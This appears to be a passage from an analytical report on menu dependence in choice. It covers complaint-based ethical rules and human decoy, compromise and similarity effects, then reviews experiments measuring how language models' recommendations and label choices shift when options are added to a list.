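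This doesn't commit Scanlon to minimising the largest complaint. In an earlier essay (1982), he held that the force of a complaint depends on how badly off the person is in absolute terms as well as on how much better they could have done. Someone who cares only about how badly off people are can avoid menu dependence by using the best-worst-result rule, which here picks the option whose poorest recipient gets the most. But that rule would take £50 from one person to give a poorer person £1, and appealing to complaints is attractive partly because it explains what is wrong with that.

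A more direct objection to switching to Y is that Ben's complaint of £7 is based on Z, which would leave Ann with nothing. If she could reasonably reject Z, it's unclear why Ben should be able to cite it against X. One answer is that Ben is pointing out how much he gives up so that Ann can have her £8, which is more when Z is possible, rather than demanding Z. But we might then want to ignore options that nobody could justify to everyone, and if Z is one of them, the adviser should go back to X.

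Ben would also gain from proposing Z even if he knew the adviser would never choose it, because the proposal raises his payment from £2 to £5. Each party in a dispute has a motive to plant an option like this, whereas an option planted when a single saver is minimising regret usually benefits an outsider.

Another objection to measuring complaints against the best available option is that it ignores how things stood before anyone acted. Beckers and colleagues discuss a case in which a hospital could kill Billy, a healthy passer-by, and use his organs to save five patients. If everyone's present state of health is the default, taking the organs harms Billy and leaving him alone harms nobody. But if we compare each outcome with the best each person could have had, each of the five has as large a complaint against leaving Billy alone as Billy has against being killed, so a rule that minimises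 the largest complaint ranks the two options equally. A fixed baseline can distinguish killing Billy from failing to save the others, and it doesn't depend on which other options are listed.

The rule also ignores how many people have a complaint. Alex Voorhoeve's *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014) proposes adding up people's claims to help, but only those that are *relevant*, meaning strong enough compared with the strongest claim they compete with. The rationale is that a person may put their own somewhat weaker claim ahead of a stranger's stronger one, but could not decently ask a rescuer to prevent their headache instead of saving someone else's life.

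Suppose a claim to be saved from death has strength 100, a claim to be saved from losing a hand has strength 40, and a claim to be saved from a sprained wrist has strength 10. Suppose also that a claim is relevant only if it is at least a quarter as strong as its strongest competitor. A rescuer can save five people from losing a hand or a hundred people from spraining a wrist. The sprain claims are just strong enough to be relevant, and they win with a total strength of 1,000 against 200. If the rescuer could also choose to save one person's life, the sprain claims would no longer be relevant, and the hand claims would win by 200 to 100. She would then switch from preventing the sprains to saving the hands because of a person she leaves to die. The hundred people could fairly ask why that person's claim should stop theirs from counting if it isn't going to be met.

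A defender can answer that the rescuer can satisfy contraction consistency only by giving up one of the three pairwise verdicts. The rescuer chooses the hands over the life, the sprains over the hands, and the life over the sprains. These verdicts form a cycle, so every choice from the full list breaks contraction consistency.

Beckers and colleagues use an argument of this kind against a cycle of judgements from the philosopher Alastair Norcross. One premature death seems worse than five million headaches. Five million headaches seem worse than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of death, which is the risk they would take by driving out for painkillers. But the same risk to five million people seems worse than the single death when it comes from a poisonous gas. They argue that the cycle isn't real, because people treat the familiar risk of driving as almost zero and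 exaggerate the unfamiliar risk of gas. If so, an adviser that reproduced all three judgements would be copying a mistake about probabilities. That explanation doesn't apply to the rescuer, whose options involve no risk.

When advice affects several people, those who lose from a switch must also be able to accept the reason for it. Ben would accept the reason for moving from X to Y, but Ann loses £4 from the move. If the trust could have paid Ben £9, she may agree that he is giving up a lot for her and that she owes him something in return. But if Ben added Z to the list himself, knowing that it would never go through, she has no reason to give up the £4.

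## Attraction, compromise and similarity effects in people

Rules that minimise regret, harm or complaints can change their ranking of two options when a third is listed, because of how the rules are written. People's rankings also change when a third option appears, usually without following any rule they could state. Someone might therefore defend an AI adviser whose rankings shift in the same way by saying that it is only choosing as its users would. That defence depends on what causes the shifts in people and whether people stand by them.

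Suppose a shop sells beer X for $1.80 a six-pack, with a quality rating of 50 out of 100, and beer Y for $2.60, with a rating of 70. Half the customers choose each. The shop then adds a third beer, Z. The table uses made-up shares to illustrate four effects.

| Effect | Price and rating of Z | Share of X | Share of Y | Share of Z | Odds of X to Y | Conditions broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
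| Attraction | $1.80, 40 | 58% | 40% | 2% | 1.45 | regularity and IIA |
| Repulsion | $1.80, 40 | 42% | 55% | 3% | 0.76 | regularity and IIA |
| Compromise | $1.00, 30 | 45% | 35% | 20% | 1.29 | IIA |
| Similarity | $1.72, 48 | 28% | 46% | 26% | 0.61 | IIA |

In the *attraction effect*, Z is a decoy that costs as much as X but is worse, and is cheaper than Y. Almost nobody buys Z, but adding it moves customers from Y to X. X's share rises, which violates regularity and therefore also IIA. In the *repulsion effect*, the same decoy moves customers from X to Y, so regularity is violated because Y's share rises.

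In the *compromise effect*, an option gains on its rival by becoming the middle one. Here Z is cheaper and worse than X, so X lies between Z and Y. X loses fewer customers than Y, although Z is more like X. This breaks IIA, but it breaks regularity only if X's share rises above its original 50%. In the *similarity effect*, Z takes most of its customers from X, the beer it resembles. The extreme case is a clone of X. Y's share rises relative to X's, which breaks IIA, but regularity holds because neither share rises above its original level.

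### The first experiments

Luce wrote in 1977 that regularity was the only general property of choice probabilities that no experiment had refuted. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, refuted it in an experiment with 153 business students. The students chose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, camera film and television sets, with each option described by two numbers. The researchers compared the shares of the two main options with and without a decoy, which favoured one option for some students and its rival for others. The favoured option's share rose in 18 of 24 comparisons, and the average gain was 9.2 percentage points. One decoy raised a car's share from 44% to 66%. Students picked the decoys only about 2% of the time. Their choices didn't seem to depend on any rule about the menu, such as the polite guest's rule about cake.

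The effect was weaker when the same people chose twice. Two weeks later, 93 of the students answered again with the decoys removed. They had chosen the favoured option 56% of the time with the decoy, and 53% of the time without it. Huber and colleagues suspected that many students repeated their earlier answers.

The effect also depended on which attribute the decoy was worse on. Decoys that were worse than the favoured option on its weaker attribute, such as a $1.80 beer rated 40, raised that option's share by 13 points. Decoys that were worse on its stronger attribute, such as a $2.20 beer rated 50, raised it by only 4. One explanation is that a low-rated decoy stretches the range of ratings, making the 20-point gap between X and Y look smaller. But a decoy rated 30, which stretches the range further, worked no better than one rated 40.

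Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, predicted the compromise effect and then found it. Among 372 marketing students, an option's share was on average 17.5 points larger when it was the middle option, and the difference was statistically significant in nine of eleven cases. The effect appeared even when the third option was unavailable. When students chose between a flat in good condition 11 miles away and a shabbier one 6 miles away, half chose the nearer one. Its share rose to 66% when the list also included a still shabbier flat 1 mile away that nobody could rent.

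The extra option may have given the students information, as frogs' legs on a menu can give a diner information about the kitchen. Huber and colleagues raised the possibility that students took the decoy for a popular product and wanted to choose as others would. A decoy might also show what the market offers. Simonson's design largely rules out this second explanation, because every question stated the range of each attribute across all brands on sale. Students comparing calculators, for example, knew that calculators had between 6 and 98 functions, whichever three were listed. Simonson also cites two studies of gambles that found the attraction effect even though people played one of their chosen gambles for real money. Listing an inferior gamble beside one with stated odds and prizes does not change the value of the better gamble.

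### Choosing in front of an audience

Simonson's explanation is that people who can't tell which option they prefer choose the one they have the best reason for. Someone torn between X and Y can't prove that price matters more than quality, but X is better than Z regardless of anyone's tastes. If the decoy works by giving people this reason to choose X, it should have a stronger effect on those who expect to have to justify their choices.

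To test this, Simonson promised some of the students confidentiality and told the others that a booklet would list their choices by name, that the class would evaluate them, and that they might have to justify them. For two beers and two cars, the study measured how much more often students chose an option when the decoy was inferior to it than when the decoy was inferior to its rival. The difference averaged about 24 points among students promised confidentiality and about 41 among the others. A pilot study with 147 students had also found a stronger attraction effect among those who expected to justify their choices.

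The audience strengthened some reasons more than others. When the decoy favoured the better, more expensive beer, 87% of the students with an audience chose that beer, compared with 67% of the others. When the decoy favoured the cheap beer, the figures were 44% and 42%. Simonson guesses that the students thought their classmates would respect the better beer.

The results for the compromise effect were mixed. An audience strengthened it in the pilot, but in the larger study the difference was only 2.6 points and not significant. Simonson notes that students at two of the three universities had taken the threat of an audience less seriously. Another 100 students predicted how a class would react to each choice. They expected less criticism of both an option that beat a decoy and a middle option, but thought only the first was easier to justify. Some described people who habitually choose the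 middle as "wishy washy".

Simonson also had 21 graduate students think aloud. Some chose the option that beat the decoy without first saying that one attribute mattered more. They tended to talk for longer and were more likely to mention that the decision was hard, which fits the idea that the decoy breaks ties. But only 39% of these choices agreed with the importance ratings the students had given earlier, compared with over 80% of the other choices. One student had rated distance 10 out of 10 and variety 4, and began by choosing the nearest supermarket, A. The student switched to C after noticing that it had more variety than B and was half a mile closer. Comparing C with B doesn't show whether C is better than A, and by the student's own ratings A and C were not close to a tie.

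Asking people for reasons may make their choices more sensitive to decoys. A decoy gives them a reason that is true and easy to check, and their audience may not notice that it compares the wrong pair of options. Simonson concludes that people who must justify their decisions think harder but don't necessarily make better ones.

Prompting people to think about regret may have the opposite effect. In *Regret aversion in reason-based choice*, Connolly and Reb report that earlier research showed it can eliminate the decoy effect. A possible explanation is that people who imagine living with a bad choice look for a reason that would satisfy them, while people who have to explain their choice to a class look for one that will sound good. The evidence is thin, though. FORRT's catalogue of replications has an entry called *Regret salience and accountability in the decoy effect*, which lists one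 attempt to repeat the 2013 experiment on this question and records the outcome as mixed. Connolly and Reb also report that independent judges considered the decoy effect unreasonable, so an adviser can't assume that users would endorse it on reflection.

### Numbers, pictures and tastes

For thirty years, most experiments on decoys described each option with a pair of numbers. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) ran 38 studies to test whether the attraction effect still occurs when people can see or taste the options. They found a significant effect in four cases out of five in the purely numerical versions, but none in 27 studies where people saw, tasted or touched at least one feature of the products, or read about it in ordinary words.

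Two of the studies used the same options and changed only how the odds were shown. People chose between a likely small prize and an unlikely large one, sometimes with a decoy slightly worse than the large one. When the odds appeared as percentages, the decoy raised the share of people choosing the large prize from 21% to 37% in one study and from 14% to 28% in the other. When the odds appeared as the shaded part of a wheel, the share barely moved (34% to 35%, and 24% to 26%).

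Several well-known demonstrations also failed to replicate. In a 2004 study of 59 MBA students, adding a print-only subscription at the same price as a print-and-web subscription raised the share who chose the combined subscription from 43% to 72%. Frederick and colleagues repeated this with hundreds of picnickers and then with about 2,000 people online, and both times adding the print-only option made the combined subscription slightly less popular. They also coined the term "repulsion effect". When they added a watery grape drink to a choice between normal grape and cherry, the share who chose normal grape fell from 53% to 39%, although the drop was just short of statistical significance.

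As *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (2025) recounts, Huber and colleagues defended the effect in 2014, arguing that a decoy can't do much if people already strongly prefer one option or don't notice that the decoy is inferior. In 2021 other researchers ran a test with films that avoided all of these problems, and found an effect of precisely zero.

Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2023), in *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, reproduced the attraction effect with pictures. They showed nearly 1,500 people photographs of olive oil bottles, without any numbers, and told them that bigger bottles cost more. With two full bottles on offer, one big and one small, 42.5% chose the big one. Adding a partly filled big bottle as a decoy raised the full big bottle's share to 69.9%. Adding a partly filled small bottle instead raised the full small bottle's share from 57.5%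 to 80.1%. The effect persisted when the researchers added price tags, and when they put the decoy at the opposite end of the row from the bottle it favoured.

Brendl and colleagues think the important difference is between quantities and qualities. People can see that one bottle holds twice as much as another, but they can't compare colours that way. In experiments with about 6,000 people, decoys produced repulsion rather than attraction when the pictures differed in qualities such as colour. A shopper who sees one white shirt and two blue ones may group the blue shirts together, so that the worse one makes the better one less appealing. This would also fit the grape drinks, but not the wheels, where the decoys had no effect even though a shaded area is a quantity. Brendl and colleagues accept that visible quantities are neither necessary nor sufficient for the attraction effect.

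According to the 2025 study of perceptual decisions, the failures may also occur because some decoys don't favour either option. Suppose people must pick the largest of three shapes. A wide rectangle of 10 by 5 and a tall one of 5 by 10 have the same area. A decoy measuring 10 by 4 looks like a worse version of the wide one, but it is smaller than both by the same amount. The researchers found an attraction effect with star-like shapes, for which the decoy was more clearly inferior to one option than to the other, but no overall effect with rectangles in the same triangular layout.

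Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, systematically varied how the options were displayed, following a plan fixed in advance. They found a robust attraction effect across the conditions they tested. Its size depended on the order of the options and on whether the values appeared as numbers or graphics, but not on whether the values were grouped by option or by attribute.

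The effect is therefore real but far from universal, and a shop can't count on producing it by adding a bad product to its shelves. It is most reliable when people compare a few options on numerical scales, which is how many comparison sites present pension funds and insurance policies.

### Reasons, regret and attention

Simonson's account can explain the attraction effect by counting wins. X beats Z and no other pair has a clear winner, so X has one more win than Y. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik, 2026) shows that a related rule, which gives each option credit for its rank on each attribute and then averages, produces the attraction effect but can't produce the compromise effect. A middle option ranks second on both attributes, so its average can't exceed those of both extremes. People who choose the middle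 option must be doing something else as well, such as avoiding criticism.

*Regret Theory Predicts Decoy Effects in Risky and Multi-attribute Choice* (Walls, Howes and Lewis) derives the effects from anticipated regret. Its model can do this because it measures regret differently from minimax regret, which ignores any option that is never the best, such as a decoy.

In the model, a buyer doesn't know which attribute will matter more. A simplified version has two equally likely futures, one where only cheapness matters and one where only quality does. In each future, the model compares each option with every other and keeps only the comparison most favorable to it. An option is therefore penalized only in a future where it is worse than everything else on the list, and the penalty depends on how far it trails the next-worst option. In the table, the penalty is that gap averaged over the two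 futures, and the score is the option's average value minus the penalty.

| Beer | Cheapness | Quality | Average value | Penalty without Z | Score | Penalty with Z | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 | **6** |
| Y | 4 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Z | 8 | 1 | 4.5 | – | – | 1.5 | 3 |

Without Z, X is the worst if quality matters and Y is the worst if price matters, so they tie. Adding Z removes X's penalty, because Z is now the worst on quality, but Y is still the worst on price. Minimax regret would leave X and Y tied. Walls and colleagues call the quantity regret, but their model is closer to maximin safety, which judges options by how far they beat the worst one. Their model also produces the compromise effect, because a middle option is never the worst on anything.

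A second version of the model rewards an option on an attribute only when it beats every other option, and the reward is its margin over the runner-up. This produces the similarity effect. If Z is nearly a copy of Y, neither can beat the other by much on quality, while X keeps its full lead on price. It also reverses the compromise effect, because a middle option is never the best on any attribute. Walls and colleagues point to an earlier study that grouped people by their choices and found the same division. One group showed attraction and compromise effects but not similarity, and two others showed similarity and a reversed compromise effect. Averaging over everyone could therefore produce a pattern that few individuals show.

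The original regret theory compares two options at a time, so it doesn't specify how to combine comparisons among three. Walls and colleagues tried several ways and kept the ones that fitted the data. This makes their result less of a prediction than the title suggests, although they reused the model's main settings from a fit to older choices between pairs of gambles. Even if the model is right about people, an adviser that used it to defend X would face the same complaint as one that used maximin safety.

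Some switches look more reasonable if people overlook options. In *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026), Li, Tang and Zhang model a buyer who at first notices only some of the options, but can be reminded of others by the ones they notice. If Z reminds customers of X, some will consider X who would otherwise have overlooked it. The model can also produce repulsion, and an out-of-stock option can have the same influence. A customer who buys X after being reminded of it has corrected an oversight, and may be better off for having seen the decoy. An adviser that had already compared X with Y before Z was added would have no such oversight to correct.

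## What added options do to language models' choices

The defense that an AI adviser chooses as its users would works only if its rankings shift as theirs do when options are added. Since 2023, researchers have tested this by adding options to language models' lists, with conflicting results. Some found the attraction effect, while a very large study found something closer to the similarity effect. In several experiments, the odds of a model choosing one option over another changed a great deal, but its recommendation usually stayed the same.

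### Early experiments with decoys

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, in *Instructed to Bias*, asked models to choose between two frying pans, phones, cars or properties, giving the price and quality rating of each. They then added a decoy that was worse than one of the two options, and measured how much this changed that option's share of the choices. They compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions further trained to follow instructions, and concluded that this training introduces or amplifies human-like biases.

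The decoy scores give this only mixed support. With instruction training, the T5 model's score rose from −0.15 to 0.20 when the decoy favoured the cheaper product, but fell from 0.02 to −0.18 when it favoured the more expensive one. GPT-4 scored 0.05 and 0.38, respectively.

Zero is also the wrong benchmark for a model that isn't comparing the products. If a model always takes the last item, and the experimenters use every order equally often, it picks the favoured option half the time from a list of two and a third of the time from a list of three, which gives a score of −0.17. The base version of GPT-3 scored −0.15 and −0.17, and Itzhak and colleagues report that it almost always took the last item. Some of the increase after instruction training may therefore just mean that the models had begun to choose by content instead of position. Without a decoy, the trained T5 chose the more expensive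 product nearly every time, so a decoy could hardly raise that product's share. When the decoy was even more expensive, the model sometimes chose the decoy, which the students in Huber and colleagues' experiment rarely did.

In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) ran a cleaner test, telling GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as recruiters for six jobs. For a nursing job, one applicant had three years' experience of clinical decision-making and six of patient care, and a rival had the reverse. The prompt said the two kinds of experience were equally important. A third candidate, the decoy, had two years of clinical decision-making and five of patient care, which is worse than the first applicant on both counts but worse than the rival on only one. They averaged the results over every order of the candidates. They read GPT-3.5's probabilities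 directly and estimated GPT-4's from 600 answers to each three-candidate question.

The decoy made the favoured applicant more likely to get the job in 11 of the 12 combinations of job and model, which violates regularity. The exception was GPT-4 hiring a mechanical engineer, and even there the effect appeared when the decoy had the same degree as the favoured applicant. With GPT-3.5, the decoy helped only when the prompt used pronouns of the same gender for the decoy and the favoured applicant, so the effect seems to depend partly on how similar the two are, even in ways irrelevant to the job.

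Valkanova and Yordanov added a warning that explained the decoy effect, gave an example and recommended ways to avoid it, but the average effect didn't change significantly for either model. For GPT-4, the warning reduced or reversed the effect for house cleaners and social psychologists, but slightly increased it for the other jobs. With only six jobs, the test could have missed a moderate improvement. Four different descriptions of the recruiter's role made no significant difference either.

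Valkanova and Yordanov point out that applicants could exploit this by submitting a second, weaker CV under a false identity. The same effect could also occur by accident if an applicant's old CV is still in the database when she sends in a new one.

### A portfolio that nobody should want

A decoy gives a chooser a reason, though not a very good one, to favour the option that beats it. Buchanan and Foster removed even that reason by adding an investment portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk than the other two. The table gives each model's IIA score, where 1 means unchanged odds. The next column gives the factor by which the odds would have to change on every question to produce that score. The last column shows how strongly the model responds to differences between portfolios, measured as the log-odds added by each percentage point of risk-adjusted return.

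| Model | IIA score | Equivalent change in odds | Strength of preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.920 | 1.2 times | 0.04 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.824 | 1.4 times | 0.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.802 | 1.5 times | 1.04 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.763 | 1.6 times | 0.16 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.644 | 2.1 times | 0.31 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.586 | 2.4 times | 0.49 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.503 | 3.0 times | 0.28 |
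| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.498 | 3.0 times | 0.39 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.327 | 5.1 times | 0.25 |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.322 | 5.2 times | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 0.301 | 5.6 times | 0.38 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.122 | 15 times | 1.48 |

These differences do not come only from the prompt's wording. Buchanan and Foster tried two other wordings on the seven models whose internal scores they could read (the Llama, Ministral, Qwen and Gemma models), and the same three models scored lowest under all three. The largest changes were for Gemma 4, which rose from 0.12 to 0.28, and Qwen 3 (14B), which rose from 0.32 to 0.48. All seven also preferred the better portfolio whenever one of a pair was plainly worse, so they could recognise a bad portfolio.

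The table doesn't reliably rank how much each model's advice can be trusted, because the scores weren't all measured the same way. Buchanan and Foster couldn't see the probabilities behind the Claude and GPT models' answers, so they estimated them by asking each three-option question 50 times. Chance differences between samples then look like changes in the odds, so even a model that satisfied IIA perfectly would score below 1. Google's interface does provide probabilities, which may partly explain why Gemini scores best of the five commercial models.

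The score also penalises models with strong preferences. If the odds fall from 1,000:1 to 200:1, they change by a factor of five, but the probability of the leading option only falls from 99.9% to 99.5%. The three models with the weakest preferences have three of the four best scores, and Gemma 4, which has the strongest preferences, has the worst score.

However, the scale of the score doesn't explain everything. Buchanan and Foster trained three copies of Llama 3.1 (8B) to have the same attitude to risk but preferences of strength 1, 2 and 4. Their IIA scores were 0.95, 0.86 and 0.50, equivalent to shifts in the log-odds of 0.10, 0.29 and 1.11. The shifts grew faster than the strength of the preferences, so the most decisive copy was the least stable even in proportion to that strength.

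Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is more stable than their strength, and that the instability shows only when the model is nearly indifferent. They don't report how many choices the added portfolio reversed, but the arithmetic supports their conclusion. A change by a factor of three can turn odds of 2 to 1 into 2 to 3, which reverses the recommendation, but it can reduce odds of 10 to 1 only to 10 to 3, which leaves the recommendation the same.

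### One more label

Rajput and colleagues counted the reversals, using 299,463 calls to Jev, the commercial labelling model. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance. Jev sorted banking queries into 77 types, requests to a digital assistant into 150, and news stories into four. The researchers measured how the odds between the correct label and the most probable wrong one shifted on *contested* texts, where both labels had at least a 5% probability. About a quarter of all the texts were contested.

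The table shows the effect of adding a third label to the pair. The typical shift is a root mean square, which treats shifts in either direction alike, and it excludes random variation between runs. The average shift keeps the direction, and a positive figure means the odds moved towards the correct label. It covers both kinds of text, with the new label listed last. The final column covers all the banking queries, contested or not, and counts a query if its top choice changed in either of two orders.

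| Label added | Typical shift in log-odds, banking | Typical shift in log-odds, assistant | Average shift | Top choice changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From an unrelated subject | 0.20 | 0.23 | +0.05 | 5.6% |
| Random, from the same set | 0.20 | 0.21 | +0.03 | 5.8% |
| Similar to the correct label | 0.31 | 0.26 | +0.01 | 5.3% |
| Similar to the wrong label | 0.32 | 0.24 | +0.10 | 5.4% |
| Paraphrase of the wrong label | 0.52 | 0.43 | +0.36 | 14.7% |

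Every kind of added label moved the odds significantly on both kinds of text. Identical runs varied by 0.15 to 0.17 in log odds, and repeating a call changed the top choice 1% of the time. A shift of 0.20 in log odds changes the odds by a factor of 1.2, and a shift of 0.52 by a factor of 1.7. Labels similar to the correct one typically shifted the log odds by about 0.3 in either direction, but the average shift was almost zero. These labels must have helped the correct answer on some texts and hurt it on others, so knowing the kind of label wouldn't have been enough to predict its effect on a given text.

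Rajput and colleagues describe the pattern as a similarity effect rather than an attraction effect. Adding a label similar to the wrong answer lowered that answer's probability, whereas an attraction effect would have raised it. But only half of the results fit this description. A similarity effect should also have lowered the correct answer's probability when the added label resembled it. Instead, such a label had no detectable effect when listed last, and moved the odds towards the correct answer by 0.10 when listed first.

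Jev also did not treat a paraphrase as a true clone. The paraphrase of the wrong label took about a third of the probability that the two versions shared, where an exact copy should take half. In a quarter of cases it scored higher than the original wording. The correct label's probability barely changed, while under Luce's condition its average would have dropped to about 0.49. Jev's menu dependence therefore protected the right answer, much as a sensible adviser's would when faced with a clone.

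Rajput and colleagues paraphrased only the wrong label, so the protection might not hold when the correct label is paraphrased. If that paraphrase also took a third of the original label's share, the correct label would fall from 0.66 to about 0.44, much closer to the wrong label's 0.34. In cases where the two labels start closer together, the wrong label could end up with a larger share than either version of the correct one.

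### Longer lists

Most real lists have more than three options, and the shifts grew steadily as the list got longer. When Rajput and colleagues filled the list with labels from unrelated subjects, the typical shift was 0.26 with four labels, 0.68 with 32 and 1.02 with 255. When they used labels from the same set until these ran out, the figures were 0.26, 0.54 and 0.80. A shift of 1 can change a probability of 0.70 to 0.46 or 0.86. A bank that sends a query to a human whenever Jev's confidence falls below a threshold would therefore need a new threshold each time it lengthened the list.

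Unrelated labels hurt performance more than related ones, which is odd because a person would skip them. In a list of 255 labels, the unrelated ones shifted the odds against the correct answer by an average of 0.31, though together they received only 6.8% of the probability. Accuracy over all the texts fell from 85.3% to 81.4%. With related labels, accuracy stayed at about 85% for lists of up to 64 labels and was 83.9% at 255.

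The length of the request doesn't seem to cause the effect. Rajput and colleagues packed up to 128 unrelated yes/no questions into the same call as a two-label question, and the average probability of the correct label changed by less than 0.001. Jev may process each question separately. The researchers also replaced the label names with neutral ones such as "Option 37" and moved the original wording into a description. The shifts were at least as large as before, so the names alone weren't responsible.

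Kev-4B, one of two small models run on the contested texts for comparison, scores every label separately and then converts the scores into probabilities, so its odds should hardly depend on the list. Adding one label shifted them by at most 0.03. But its accuracy fell from 74.7% with two labels to 57.8% with 255 unrelated ones, because every extra label received a share of the probability. Jev's accuracy on the same texts fell less, from 72.9% to 62.7%. A system that compares labels with one another may be better at ruling out those that don't belong, so some menu dependence may be a side effect of this useful ability.

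The other model was a general language model with 4 billion parameters, which read the whole list in its prompt. One added label typically changed its odds by a factor of two to three (0.70 to 1.10 in log-odds). That is close to the median across models in Buchanan and Foster's table, a factor of about 2.7. Jev's smaller shifts may therefore reflect its design as a product for choosing from lists more than the behavior of language models in general.

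### When the recommendation changes

Adding a label that wasn't a paraphrase changed Jev's top choice on 14 to 16% of contested banking queries, compared with 5 to 6% of all banking queries. About a third of the queries were contested, so contested queries account for most of the changes. This is more direct evidence than Buchanan and Foster's that reversals happen mainly when two options are close.

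Adding paraphrases changed the top choice for 31% of the contested queries. Some of those changes were presumably from the wrong label to its own paraphrase, which wouldn't matter to users. The other changes did little harm on average. Accuracy was 85.5% with two labels and between 85.3% and 86.1% with three, so adding a label must have corrected about as many answers as it spoiled. Users who receive the spoiled answers are still worse off, and in a choice of pension fund there may be no answer key to identify those answers.

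Reversals may be more common when the options are long texts. Many developers use language models as judges to rank answers written by other models. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, had two such judges rank three answers, then replaced the third and checked whether the ranking of the first two had reversed. They always listed the first two in the same order. With the third answer listed last, the ranking reversed in 10.5% of cases for Llama 3 (8B) and 7.1% for Llama 3 (70B). With the third answer listed first, the figures were 17.0% and 13.5%.

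These figures aren't directly comparable with Jev's, because replacing one option with another combines the effects of removing the first and adding the second. Tripathi and colleagues also don't report how often the judges would have reversed the order if asked the same question twice, and they don't separate close pairs from clear ones. But some inconsistency was unavoidable, because cyclic preferences make choices depend on which options are listed. When Tripathi and colleagues asked the same judges to compare answers two at a time, 10.8% of cases for the smaller model and 7.6% for the larger one were intransitive.

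### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments differ in what the researchers added, what they asked the model to do and how they measured the result.

| Experiment | Task | Option added | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itzhak and colleagues | Choose a product | Worse than one option | Share of picks | From −0.18 to +0.38 |
| Valkanova and Yordanov | Hire an applicant | Worse than one option | Probability | Attraction in 11 of 12 cases |
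| Buchanan and Foster | Choose a portfolio | Worse than both options | Odds | Changed by a factor of 1.2 to 15 |
| Rajput and colleagues | Find the correct label | Similar, unrelated or paraphrased | Odds and top choice | Changed by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7; 5 to 15% of top choices changed |
| Tripathi and colleagues | Rank written answers | A different third answer | Order of the first two | Reversed in 7 to 17% of cases |

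The findings on attraction and similarity conflict mostly because the options differed. The weaker nurse is a decoy in the strict sense, whereas labels don't have separate attributes like years of experience. A label fits the text well or badly, and the ones Rajput and colleagues added mostly fitted worse than both leading labels. Their result therefore doesn't show that Jev would resist a real decoy, and they list testing one as future work.

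The findings on options that are worse than both of the others are harder to reconcile. When Valkanova and Yordanov tried decoys in every position, applicants who were worse than both main candidates had little influence on the choice. Buchanan and Foster's added portfolios were also worse than both main options, yet they changed the odds by a factor of three or more in half the models. GPT-4 was in the first study and GPT-4o in the second, so the difference seems unlikely to come only from the models.

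A possible explanation is that adding any option weakens or strengthens all of a model's preferences by the same proportion. Suppose a third option shrinks every gap in log-odds by a quarter. A gap of 4 becomes 3, and the odds fall from 55:1 to 20:1, a factor of 2.7. A gap of 0.4 becomes 0.3, and the odds fall by a factor of only 1.1. Valkanova and Yordanov designed their main candidates to be evenly matched, so they would have seen almost no effect, while experimenters who included lopsided pairs would have seen large shifts. Jev's results hint at this, since unrelated labels moved the odds towards the correct answer only if it was already ahead. But a proportional change can't reverse a preference, so it couldn't explain the reversals.

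Whether an effect appears can depend on how it is measured. In the earlier beer example of the compromise effect, X's share falls from 50% to 45% while Y's falls from 50% to 35%. Itzhak and colleagues' score would be −0.05, which would suggest a small effect in the wrong direction. But the odds of choosing X over Y rise by a factor of 1.3, and someone who recorded only the most popular choice would see X go from a tie to a clear lead.

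All these researchers took some care over the order of the list, usually by averaging over several orders. Averaging is the right way to isolate the effect of the added option, but a user who asks once gets an answer based on only one order. Valkanova and Yordanov found that the probabilities varied strongly between orders even within a single condition.

Buchanan and Foster also didn't test an ordinary third portfolio, so they lacked a comparison that Rajput and colleagues had. Adding any third option changes the prompt, which then mentions three portfolios and three letters, so we can't tell how much of the shift came from the new portfolio being bad. In Jev's case, an unrelated label produced about half the shift that a paraphrase did, which suggests that lengthening the list has a substantial effect by itself.

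The format of the options might also matter. In people, the attraction effect is most reliable with numbers, and the clearest evidence of it in models also comes from options described by numbers or by ranked categories such as degrees. Xie, Huang and Busemeyer (2025), in *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models*, report that several GPT models showed the similarity, attraction, repulsion and compromise effects known from people. The models were still sensitive to the other options when asked for suggestions and for lists of pros and cons, which is closer to how people use an adviser. Writing out the reasons doesn't seem to have removed this sensitivity, and Simonson's students were more sensitive to decoys when they expected to justify their choices.

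### Larger models and more reasoning

Larger models mostly do worse than smaller ones in Buchanan and Foster's table. The larger Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models score lower than the smaller ones, GPT-4o scores lower than GPT-4o mini, and the two Claude models are level. The larger Llama and Qwen models also have stronger preferences, which accounts for some of this. In the hiring experiment, the average decoy effect was larger in GPT-4 than in GPT-3.5. In the ranking experiment, however, the larger Llama 3 judge made fewer reversals.

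Buchanan and Foster ran their IIA test only on answers given without reasoning first, and Valkanova and Yordanov required single-letter answers. The latest models usually reason before they answer, so those results may not carry over. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, give some indirect evidence on this. They always offered two products, one standard and one premium, and varied the situation the shopper described, such as buying themselves a small reward or making an ordinary purchase. Because the menu stayed the same, the experiment measures sensitivity to context in general rather than menu dependence.

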